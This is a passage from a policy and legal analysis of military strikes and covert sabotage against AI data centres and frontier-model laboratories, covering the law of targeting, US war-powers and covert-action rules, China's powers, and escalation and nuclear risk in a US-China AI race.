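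The attackers also benefited from being close to their targets. Iran fired across the Gulf, and Ukraine, which also had more than four years of practice, shares a long border with Russia. China would have no such advantage against American sites. An American attack on China would face a large air-defence network, perhaps with extra protection around the most important sites. The campaigns in 2026 were also much smaller than the ones in Choussat's model.

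### When a data centre is a military objective

The military historian OBrien (2026) predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that data centres will almost certainly become accepted strategic targets, even in conflicts short of war. OBrien may be right about what states will do, but an attack on a data centre can be effective and still be unlawful.

The law of armed conflict applies as soon as one state begins hostilities against another, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A government that bombed a foreign data centre in peacetime would have to obey that law from the first strike. The UN Charter's ban on force would also apply, and choosing a lawful target would not excuse a breach of it.

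Under the law of targeting, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object, and armies may not attack civilian objects. The accepted definition of a military objective comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not, but customary law binds them to the same definition.

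To be a military objective, an object must pass both parts of a test:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, written after Ukrainian drones killed eight workers at two Russian retail warehouses in July, explains how the test applies to ordinary buildings. A warehouse or power plant is not military by nature, and by the same reasoning neither is a commercial data centre. Its status will usually depend on its use (what it does now) or its purpose (what the enemy intends to do with it later).

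The first part of the test is fairly easy to meet. A data centre that stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI contributes to military action, even if most of its customers are civilians. The building itself has to serve the military, so Amazon's Pentagon contracts do not settle the status of its sites in the Gulf.

The second part of the test is stricter. The advantage must be concrete, and political, economic or psychological gains do not count, nor does general pressure on the enemy to negotiate. An army must apply the test to each object separately, so it could not declare a rival's whole AI industry a target. It must also reapply the test over time, because a data centre becomes civilian again when its military use ends, unless there is good reason to expect that use to resume.

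The attacker must establish all this before it strikes. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian, and the US military's manual includes a similar presumption. Few commanders are certain, so the legal test is whether the evidence was strong enough, given what the attack could achieve and how many civilians it would harm if the intelligence was wrong. Nhamo writes that an attacker never has to prove which workload justified a strike. That may be true in public debate during a war, but a commander who attacks with too little information breaks the law whether or not anyone can prove it at the time.

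Iran's stated reason fails this requirement, because an army may not bomb a building to find out whether it is a military objective. If no armed force was using the Amazon sites or almost certain to use them, the strikes on them were illegal. Just Security could not determine from public information whether this was so. Russia's claim that Ukrainian sites processed military intelligence would, if true, be a valid ground for attacking them.

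Zelensky's stated motive of responding in kind is not a legal defence. Additional Protocol I forbids its parties to attack civilian objects in reprisal, whatever the enemy did first. Ukraine would have to show that each Yandex or Sberbank site was itself a military objective. Balakovo would be the hardest to justify, because the site was unfinished and not yet in use. Ukraine would need reliable evidence that the Russian military was going to use it.

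### A commercial site that trains a frontier model

Suppose two countries are at war and a company in one of them is training a frontier model. The company has no military customers, and the armed forces do not use its data centre. The data centre is civilian by use, so an enemy that wanted to attack it lawfully would have to argue that its purpose, meaning its intended future use, is military.

According to Just Security, an object that the enemy might later use for military ends can lawfully be targeted only if the evidence is reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will in fact use it that way. That the enemy could convert it is not enough. In the warehouse case, electronic parts that could go into a drone remained civilian until the military bought them or someone definitively committed them to military production. A general-purpose model is similar, since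 an army might buy access to it, but so might anyone else.

The enemy's best reply is that armies buy frontier models, so the US military will use the next American one too. By early 2026 the military had deployed Anthropic's Claude extensively, and reports suggest that it kept using the company's coding tool in the war with Iran even after the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The reply would be persuasive if the developer had already agreed to supply the new model to the armed forces. Without such an agreement, the enemy has only a generalisation about the industry, but the law requires evidence about the particular site.

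The site and the model are also separate objects. An army might run the finished model on its own computers rather than in the building where the company trained it. The building would then contribute to military action only while the company was training or updating the model there. According to Just Security, a site's past use to train a system that an army now uses does not by itself make the site a target.

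| What the data centre does | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Runs AI that enemy forces are using | Yes |
| Stores military intelligence that is also backed up elsewhere | Usually, though hitting one copy brings little advantage |
| Is training a model for the armed forces | Yes, if disrupting it offers a definite advantage |
| Trained a military model in the past and has no further role | No |
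| Is training a commercial model that an army might buy | No |
| Earns money that helps to pay for the war | Not in most states' view, but possibly in the American view |

The last row reflects a dispute over what it means to contribute to military action. The United States counts anything that sustains an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that finance a war. Most states reject this because almost any productive business would then qualify. An enemy that adopted the American interpretation could argue that a very profitable AI company's taxes sustain the war effort. The United States has more such companies than any other country, so it has a lot to lose if others accept its interpretation.

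The law requires the military advantage from an attack to be definite, however large it is. A government that feared superintelligence might argue that preventing it would be the greatest military advantage imaginable, but that advantage would depend on forecasts that the training run would succeed, that the model would be decisive and that the enemy would use it as a weapon. If the enemy government had taken over the project and said it would use the result in the current war, the site would no longer be purely commercial and the argument would be much stronger.

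### Proportionality and buildings with two uses

Even when a data centre is a military objective, an attack on it can be illegal. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm.

Many data centres are dual-use objects that house military and civilian work in the same building. States agree that such a building can be a military objective as a whole. The United States and Israel do not count damage to its civilian parts separately if an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many lawyers hold that the attacker must weigh the loss of any servers it can identify as purely civilian.

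Suppose an army uses one in 20 of the servers in a building, and a missile would destroy them all. On the American and Israeli view, the loss of the other servers is not weighed against the military advantage. On the ICRC's view it is, and the attack might be illegal if the army had copies of its data elsewhere, because the advantage would then be small. Harm to people and to neighbouring buildings counts on both views. A campus of separate buildings has more protection, because only the buildings in military use are potential targets.

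Under the ICRC's view, an attacker would also have to, where feasible, cut off the enemy's access by a cyber operation or hit only the hall that holds the military servers. A state with excellent hackers might therefore find it harder to justify a missile strike than a state without them.

Harm that follows from the loss of a service counts in the proportionality assessment if it is foreseeable and serious, such as deaths caused by disabling a hospital's systems. Inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance, does not count. Lawyers disagree about whether a computer system's loss of function counts in itself, and about whether data are an object at all. If data are not an object, the permanent loss of Yandex customers' files would not count in itself. An attacker may also not know which services a site supports, because cloud companies keep this information confidential.

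These rules would give little protection to a site used only to train AI models. Few civilians would depend on it day to day, so an attacker could expect little civilian harm beyond injuries to staff and damage nearby. Almost all of its legal protection would come from its status as a civilian object, and it would lose most of that protection if it began military work.

Governments must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from enemy attacks, for example by keeping military and civilian computing apart. South Korea has a separate data centre for sensitive defence documents, and Amazon makes self-contained units for the Pentagon. Israel argues that commercial clouds provide capabilities that state-owned sites can't match. That argument will become more persuasive as a few companies come to own more of the best AI chips, but military use of commercial clouds puts more civilian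 computing at risk.

A nuclear power station that supplies a data centre has more legal protection than an ordinary power station. The Balakovo site was meant to draw on a nearby nuclear power station. Additional Protocol I gives such stations special protection against attacks that could release radiation, with very narrow exceptions. States outside the treaty, such as the United States, have only a weaker customary duty to take particular care.

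### Staff and neutral countries

Engineers and researchers who work for an AI company are civilians, even inside a building that is a lawful target. An attacker must count their expected deaths and injuries when assessing proportionality. Their presence does not make the building immune, but it may affect when the attacker should strike. Just Security suggests that Ukraine may have hit the Russian warehouses in the early morning because fewer people would be at work.

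Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and training a commercial model is not direct participation. An army therefore could not lawfully kill researchers to slow a company's work, even if only a few hundred people are critical to frontier research.

A data centre may also be in a country that has stayed out of the war. Warring states must generally respect neutral territory, and a neutral state must not let either side use its territory as a base for military operations. If the neutral state fails to stop such use, many lawyers think the other side may act against that use. How these rules apply to cloud computing is unsettled. A 1907 Hague convention allows neutral states to leave privately owned telegraph and telephone lines open to both sides, but a data centre that runs an army's AI does much more than carry messages.

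Iran had started an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by bombarding them, so neutrality did not decide the Amazon cases. Neutrality could matter a great deal in a war between the United States and China, because American companies are building large sites abroad. If one of those sites were only training a commercial model, neither side would have legal grounds to attack it. A strike would be an attack on the host country, which could defend itself and ask its allies to join in.

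## What national law lets a government order

A leader willing to break international law still needs soldiers, spies and officials to carry out the order, and national law determines whether they must obey. According to *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (Anderson, 2026), US government lawyers have long held that the UN Charter does not limit the president's authority under domestic law, and the Trump administration repeated this position in its legal memo on the capture of Nicolás Maduro. An order to bomb a foreign data centre could therefore be valid under US law even if it violated international law.

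### Who may order a strike

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Congress last declared war in 1942. It has since passed narrower authorisations of force, such as the one against those responsible for the attacks of September 2001, but none covers China. A president who wanted to strike a Chinese AI project would have to ask Congress or claim the power to act alone.

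Presidents usually claim it. Courts have mostly avoided the question, so the working rules come from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which Just Security likens to an internal Supreme Court for the executive branch. Administrations of both parties have used its two-part test, as speakers at a Brookings event noted. The president may act without Congress if:

- the operation serves a sufficiently important national interest, and
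- its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense.

The first part rules out almost nothing, because the lawyers ask only whether a president could reasonably conclude that such an interest exists. Slowing a rival's attempt to build superintelligence would meet that standard.

The second part is stricter, but the Maduro memo loosened it. The Justice Department released a redacted version in January 2026 (Pompilio 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). Earlier opinions had weighed several factors, including whether an operation was defensive, but Anderson writes that under the memo the main factor is the danger to American troops. It uses the deployments of 20,000 personnel to Haiti and Bosnia in the 1990s as a baseline, and American losses in Vietnam and Iraq as a guide to when an operation becomes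 a war. Air power counts in the president's favour. Anderson concludes that, on this reading, a president could justify nearly any operation against a weaker state.

China is strong enough that missile strikes on its data centres could start a war that killed as many Americans as Vietnam did, so even the loosened test should require the president to seek approval from Congress. But the test depends on what the president expects, and a president could say that a limited strike on China would not lead to a major war. The memo's lawyers were cautious about making that kind of judgment themselves. Just Security points out that they wrote only that the president "likely could conclude" that the Venezuela operation fell short of war. A strike on a rival's chips in a small third country would pass the test much more easily.

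The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to end the hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. The president can extend this limit to 90 days to allow a safe withdrawal. The deadline wouldn't affect a single night of bombing, but it would matter in a long campaign like the largest one in Choussat's model.

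### What happened over Iran

In June 2025 President Trump ordered strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites without asking Congress. The Cipher Brief's *Operation Midnight and the President's War Powers* found that the strikes drew no meaningful backlash from Congress or the public. Anderson had thought beforehand that a limited air strike of this kind could fit the executive branch's traditional views. The operation is the closest American precedent for a strike on AI, because it was short and targeted a technology programme.

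The war that began on 28 February 2026 strained the 60-day limit further. Trump reported it on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April, but he also said "We're in a war" at a political event. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* rejects the letter's claim, because the US Navy was still blockading Iran and had fired on and seized an Iranian ship during the ceasefire.

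Earlier presidents had avoided the deadline in other ways. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air operations in Libya no longer counted as hostilities, partly because Americans were in little danger. In 1987–88 the Reagan administration treated at least ten months of clashes with Iran as separate incidents, which let it restart the clock after each one.

This time Congress did object. On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a House-passed resolution directing Trump to end the war. It was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution under the 1973 law, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). But the resolution did not go to the president for signature, and under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it probably had no legal force. A day later the Senate rejected a version that could have become binding. American strikes resumed on 7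 July, and Trump sent Congress a new report that suggested open-ended operations (Roll Call, *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran*, 2026).

On 24 September another resolution failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that NIAC Action, an Iranian American group, sued the same day to have the war declared unconstitutional. By November the war was almost nine months old, and Congress had never authorised it. Democrats won both chambers that month, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

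Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, argues in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that courts have never limited such attacks, and that Congress and the public rarely do until after a disaster. Anderson disagrees that the law is irrelevant, arguing that past legal practice makes some operations easier to undertake than others, and that a president who goes well beyond it ends up more isolated.

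The Iran record supports Goldsmith's view that the law cannot stop a president who has decided to attack. The law did force Trump to give Congress a written legal basis and acknowledge that hostilities had begun, and it made senators vote in public. But after a strike on an AI project, the first required report could reach Congress two days after the attack. Anderson's point matters more at the planning stage. It suggests that the law favours small, quick operations over long campaigns, but a small strike on data centres would delay AI development by only a few months.

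### Covert action and military hacking

Sabotage falls under separate American rules for covert action, which the law defines as an effort to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve it in a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of a federal statute, but the law does not address breaches of international law.

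The president must normally tell the intelligence committees of both chambers before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can notify only eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The committees do not vote on the operation, but they can object privately or try to cut its funding in a later budget. Members who object publicly would be disclosing classified information.

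Secret cyber operations are easier to authorise when the military carries them out, because they need an order from the president or the defence secretary but not a presidential finding. The covert-action rules exempt "traditional" military activities, and in 2018 Congress declared that secret military operations in cyberspace qualify. Another provision from the same year authorises proportionate cyber operations against China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in response to an active, systematic campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. A government could cite Chinese hacking of American AI companies, but the provision only allows it to disrupt the attackers, so it is doubtful that it would cover an operation against a laboratory that had hacked nobody.

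| | Open strike | Covert action | Military cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | President | President, in a written finding | President or defence secretary |
| Who in Congress must hear of it | Leaders of both chambers | Intelligence committees, or eight members | Defence committees, if the operation is sensitive |
| When | Within 48 hours | Normally before it starts | Within 48 hours |
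| Time limit | 60 to 90 days, disputed in practice | None | None in practice |

The War Powers Resolution contains no exemption for cyber operations, but presidents would probably deny that it applies to them. In November 2025 an official argued that the bombing of alleged drug boats did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution because the crews could not endanger American personnel. That argument would be stronger for a cyber operation, since someone corrupting a training run from a desk in Maryland is in even less danger.

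The legal route would depend mostly on the method. An agency would need a finding to bribe an engineer or tamper with cooling equipment before delivery, and the CIA would probably do the job. Corrupting a model over a network could be done as a covert action or a military operation, and the military route requires less advance notice. Stealing weights without damaging anything is intelligence collection, which needs no finding. So a covert programme against Chinese AI could run for years with only a few dozen members of Congress aware of it. These rules restrain sabotage less than they restrain a strike, except that a senior official must take responsibility for it.

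### Halting or seizing a laboratory at home

A president has less freedom to act against an American company. Congress has passed no law that expressly lets the president order a laboratory to stop training a model, and a covert-action finding does not authorize sabotaging a laboratory in the United States.

The leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, dates from the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman claimed this power as president and commander in chief, without relying on a statute. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

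Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard guide to the limits of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has approved the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Jackson added that command of the armed forces does not make the president commander of the country's industries. A president who seized an AI laboratory because its next model was too dangerous would probably start in the uncertain category, and would struggle to distinguish the case from Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

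However, the government held the steel mills for most of the 55 days before it lost, because higher courts suspended an early ruling against it. Fifty-five days would be long enough to copy a laboratory's models or ruin a training run, and a court could not undo either by returning the building.

To avoid Truman's problem, a president would look for a statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers and direct how industry uses scarce materials and facilities. These powers suit pooling compute after an attack better than ordering a halt, because the act exists to get more out of industry for national defence. A president might try to deprive a laboratory of chips by allocating them to someone else, but controlling the civilian market requires a finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and no court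 has ruled on using the act this way. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

Other laws on industrial mobilisation still let the president take possession of a plant that refuses military orders, though one applies only during war or when war is imminent. Congress wrote them for factories, and nobody has tested whether they cover data centres. Because they depend on a company refusing military orders, they suit a takeover better than a shutdown. The government would also owe compensation, which for a leading AI company could be hundreds of billions of dollars.

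The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. This would work well against a Chinese company's American business, and might let the president cut a domestic laboratory off from foreign investors or customers. The law would be hard to apply to an American model that was dangerous because of its own design. In 2020 judges blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, partly because the law exempts "informational materials", and a developer might argue that model weights qualify. The law allows confiscation only from foreign owners involved in hostilities or attacks on the United States.

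### The Anthropic dispute

The government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is an example of these powers in use, although the government wanted wider use of the company's AI, not to stop it. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms allowing all lawful uses and threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Lawfare reports that the administration apparently dropped that threat in favour of labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

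Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech and denied it due process. MeriTalk reports that her ruling permanently blocked the label but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. A week later, a Pentagon official said the label still stood. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the decision rests on a broad reading of that statute.

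Judges gave the government the most freedom when it was acting as a customer. Neither ruling suggests that the government could have stopped Anthropic from training models or selling them to others. The case took more than six months to reach the appeals court's decision, which is a long time in AI development, and a company that depends on federal contracts might give in rather than wait.

Domestic law therefore seriously constrains an open seizure or forced halt that Congress has not authorised. Congress could remove most of that constraint with a single statute, and might do so quickly after a frightening incident. A president acting under such a statute would be in Jackson's strongest category of presidential power.

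### China

The Communist Party leadership decides whether China goes to war, although the law formally gives that decision to the legislature and its standing committee. Xi Jinping heads both the party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Chinese law allows national mobilisation when the country's "development interests" are under threat, a phrase broad enough to cover access to advanced chips. Other laws let the state requisition civilian resources and oblige companies to assist intelligence agencies.

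The Chinese government could halt or absorb a domestic AI laboratory far more easily than the U.S. government could. Chinese regulators already control which AI services companies may offer the public, and a company could not expect a court to overrule the party leadership on a matter of national security. For action abroad, China publishes no equivalent of the U.S. covert-action statute, so outsiders cannot tell whether Xi would have to personally approve sabotage of an American training run or whether an intelligence or military agency could order it alone.

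## How an operation could escalate

Whether an attack on an AI project escalated would depend heavily on how the target government interpreted it. Its leaders might have only hours to decide who was responsible, what the attacker wanted and whether more attacks were coming.

### What the target would see

Suppose a fire destroys the power equipment at an American data centre that is training a frontier model. The cause could be an accident, a criminal or a Chinese attempt to delay the model. The fire could also be the first attack in a war, because the same site may run software that the armed forces need. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that attacks on an enemy's military capabilities, including military AI, can suggest that the attacker is preparing for war. Attacks on many sites at once would strengthen that impression, and in Choussat's model a long delay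 requires hitting several dozen sites.

An attacker could announce that it only wanted to slow AI development, but its credibility would depend partly on what it did with its own AI projects. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. If China offered to limit its own development too, the two countries could negotiate a joint slowdown more easily. A state that attacked because it feared loss of control could make that offer sincerely, but for one that attacked to catch up, limiting its own development would defeat the purpose.

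Secret attacks can also mislead both governments about their strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. The political scientist James Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, suggests that the fear of hidden intrusions could instead make governments more cautious, because they would doubt their ability to carry out any complex operation. That would help only if leaders suspected a breach, which a skilled saboteur tries to prevent.

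The target might retaliate to deter a second attack, to destroy the attacker's means of carrying one out, or to satisfy an angry public. Damaging the attacker's AI sector in return might not be enough to deter it. A country losing the AI race may be willing to sacrifice its own weaker projects to stop the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would then have to threaten something the attacker valued more, and the conflict would spread beyond AI.

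A reader commenting on Delaney's review is more optimistic, arguing that American hawks who wanted a wider war would have to compete with officials who preferred the simpler option of stepping up cyber operations against China. This is plausible after sabotage that kills nobody, but much less so after missiles have hit American soil.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means convincing a state either that its plan will fail (deterrence by denial) or that the other side will make it suffer more than the plan is worth, even if the plan succeeds (deterrence by punishment).

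MAIM relies mainly on denial, because the threat is to disable a project before it produces a superintelligence. In the earlier formula for the leader's choice, p is the chance that sabotage stops the project (denial), and C is the leader's other losses (punishment). If sabotage would delay the project by only weeks or months, p is low, and a rival that wants a stronger threat has to increase C. It can do this by threatening targets unrelated to AI, a step at the top of the MAIM ladder, but it is then threatening an ordinary war.

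The country that expects sabotage can use both kinds of deterrence too, by protecting its sites and by threatening to retaliate. Mueller notes that protection deters poorly when attackers have little to lose, because they may try even if they will probably fail. Threats deter poorly when attackers expect to stay anonymous. Cyber attackers can have little to lose and also stay anonymous, so no country is likely to deter all cyber sabotage. A threat of nuclear retaliation is believable against a massive attack but not against a ruined training run, and neither side can be sure how severe an attack must be before the threat becomes believable.

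### Whether small steps would communicate limits

Delaney lists six actions China might take against American AI, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Damage that nobody can trace to China, perhaps by hired criminals.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
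6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States, to destroy electronics over a wide area.

Delaney considers the later actions much less likely than the earlier ones, which are meant to serve as warnings.

States constantly hack each other without going to war, which suggests that they can keep hacking from escalating. There is less reason to think they can contain the physical attacks that might follow. The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme went from Stuxnet to explosions to open bombing over about 15 years, and Iran kept enriching uranium. Each step showed that the attackers were willing to do more without making clear where they would stop.

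There is also no agreed ranking of attacks by severity. The MAIM ladder leaves out assassination, whereas Delaney ranks killing researchers as less severe than bombing buildings. Many governments would find the murder of several citizens harder to tolerate than damage to an empty building. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, but suggests that it depends on how much the victim's armed forces rely on AI. That reliance is growing, so an attack that a government would tolerate today might lead to war if it happened in a few years.

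The target might also be unable to tell a conventional strike from a nuclear one in time. Delaney writes that China's long-range missiles apparently cannot carry out a strike that Washington would know was non-nuclear. A conventional attack on a data centre could therefore look like a nuclear one until the warheads landed, perhaps half an hour after launch. American leaders could wait until then to respond, because a handful of missiles could not destroy their arsenal, but Chinese planners could not count on them to do so.

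Even if the leading state understood the warning, it might carry on because it thought it was a few months from a decisive advantage and only had to hold out until the system was ready. Its rival might be just as determined. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same way. Gradual steps work best when both sides can risk stopping to negotiate. The two governments might not think they could if each believed the next few months would decide its future.

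### Nuclear weapons and the fear of superintelligence

Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided a major direct war. In his chapter in the Perry World House collection, Fearon explains why military superiority does not make such a war safe. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army to reach the point where it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now even a much weaker state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities while losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its conventional forces are weaker.

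Nuclear powers have fought each other in limited conflicts. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999. In May 2025 India fired missiles at targets inside Pakistan, and the two countries struck each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire within days. Ukraine and Iran, which have no nuclear weapons, have attacked Russia and Israel on their own territory. None of these conflicts led to nuclear use, so a limited strike on a nuclear power's territory would not necessarily do so either. But India and Pakistan could both stop without fearing that the other would soon dominate them permanently, a fear that states competing over AI might have.

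Fear of superintelligence could weaken nuclear restraint if a government came to doubt that its own nuclear weapons would still deter attack. Fearon thinks they would, because an attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys or hide weapons elsewhere. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues are less sure in *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI. In a scenario they offer as an illustration, not a forecast, AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. That would bring a century's progress by 2040 and might expose submarines that navies had expected to stay hidden for decades. They found no consensus among security experts.

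Fearon has the better argument about a completely successful surprise attack, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success and could not be. But leaders may act on their fears, and Fearon expects the greater danger to come in an intense crisis, when each side worries that the other might strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference between nuclear deterrence and an AGI race in mathematical terms. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from nuclear retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of making the attempt. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than

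V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker needs a prize of about 12 when its chance of success is 90 percent, and 910 when the chance is 10 percent. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting the better choice for almost any prize. The paper argues that an AGI race has no such restraint, because the state that loses cannot strike back and so cannot safely wait.

That conclusion assumes that AGI brings complete domination, which Fearon denies. Also, if a state bombed a rival's AI project before it was finished, the rival's nuclear weapons would still work, so the attacker would face the dangers of a nuclear standoff as well as those of the race.

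A simple comparison illustrates what that attacker has to weigh. Let r be the chance that its attack leads to nuclear war and N the loss from such a war. Let q be the chance of domination if it does nothing, W the loss from domination, and s the share of that danger the attack removes. Ignoring other costs, the attack makes sense if

rN < sqW

Suppose a state's leaders think domination would be as bad as nuclear war. If they put the chance of domination at 10 percent and expect an attack to halve it, they should accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 5 percent. If they put the chance at 90 percent and still expect an attack to halve it, they should accept a risk of up to 45 percent. But a strike that only postpones the danger by a few months barely reduces the chance of domination, so it is not worth even a small risk of nuclear war. Fear of superintelligence could therefore lead a government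 to risk nuclear war, but only if it was both very frightened and confident that bombing would work.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. The Cuban crisis also gives a reason to expect caution, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike even though he had photographs of the Soviet missiles, which were better evidence than anyone is likely to have about a training run.

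### A forecast of nuclear escalation through 2030

As a starting point for judging nuclear risk, *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) gives an estimated 1.3 percent chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030. The figure combines the estimates of 20 specialists and professional forecasters. In a 2024 study, about 150 experts and forecasters gave a similar figure, 1 percent.

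The participants then voted that deploying American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific would raise the risk most. They estimated how likely various crises were and how much each would increase the chance of such a deployment. Hu and colleagues combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how one event changes the probability of others.

| Situation | Chance of US nuclear deployment in the region | Chance of a US-China nuclear exchange before 2030 |
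|---|---|---|
| No Chinese attack on Taiwan | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| China attacks Taiwan but does not gain control | 15% | 1.5% |
| China attacks Taiwan and gains control | 38% | 2.0% |
| Korean war with at least 100 deaths | 19% | 1.6% |
| US deploys nuclear weapons in the region | Assumed | 3.4% |
| US does not deploy them | None | 1.1% |

The figures for a Taiwan war are probably too low. In the model, a crisis affects nuclear risk only by making an American deployment more likely, so no crisis can raise the risk above 3.4 percent. The participants gave China a 36 percent chance of gaining control if it attacked. That implies an average nuclear risk of about 1.7 percent in a Taiwan war, only half a percentage point higher than without one. A war between two nuclear powers could escalate in many other ways, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge leaving out several, including cyber operations, attacks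 on national leaders and failures of early-warning systems. They recommend using the results to compare dangers rather than as standalone estimates.

An attack on AI infrastructure is not among the crises in the study. The 1.3 percent figure also assumes no major change in policy or strategy, and bombing Chinese data centres would be a very large change. The risk after such an attack would almost certainly be higher, but the study provides no way to estimate by how much.

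### War over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could remove many of the political obstacles to attacking AI sites. Delaney notes that once fighting had begun, Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. The attacker would no longer have to decide whether to start a war, and its forces would already be on alert. It could describe a data centre as another military target, though it would still need evidence that the site contributed to military action.

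*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, argues that China may well attack Taiwan before leaders in either country take AGI seriously. It cites Manifold, a prediction market that uses mostly play money, which put the chance of an invasion at 22 percent by the end of 2027 (slightly too high, in the essay's view) and 37 percent before 2030. Participants in Hu and colleagues' study gave an 11 percent chance of a large-scale military conflict across the strait by 2030. Their figure deserves more weight because they were trained in forecasting and discussed the scenario in detail. Even so, it is far above their estimate for nuclear war.

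Such a war would probably slow AI development even if neither side intended it to. The essay predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry in a shooting war. It cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that global production of processors would fall to the levels of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The United States might then bomb Chinese chip plants, especially if China had destroyed Taiwan's. If China disabled American plants by cyberattack, the United States would probably retaliate in kind, leaving few advanced plants working anywhere.

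During the war, leaders might also come to see AI as decisive. The essay predicts that this would lead to assassinations, attacks on chip plants and data centres, and secret crash programmes, with little room for safety research. Attacks first meant to weaken the enemy's economy could become an operation to slow its AI development without any obvious change in targets.

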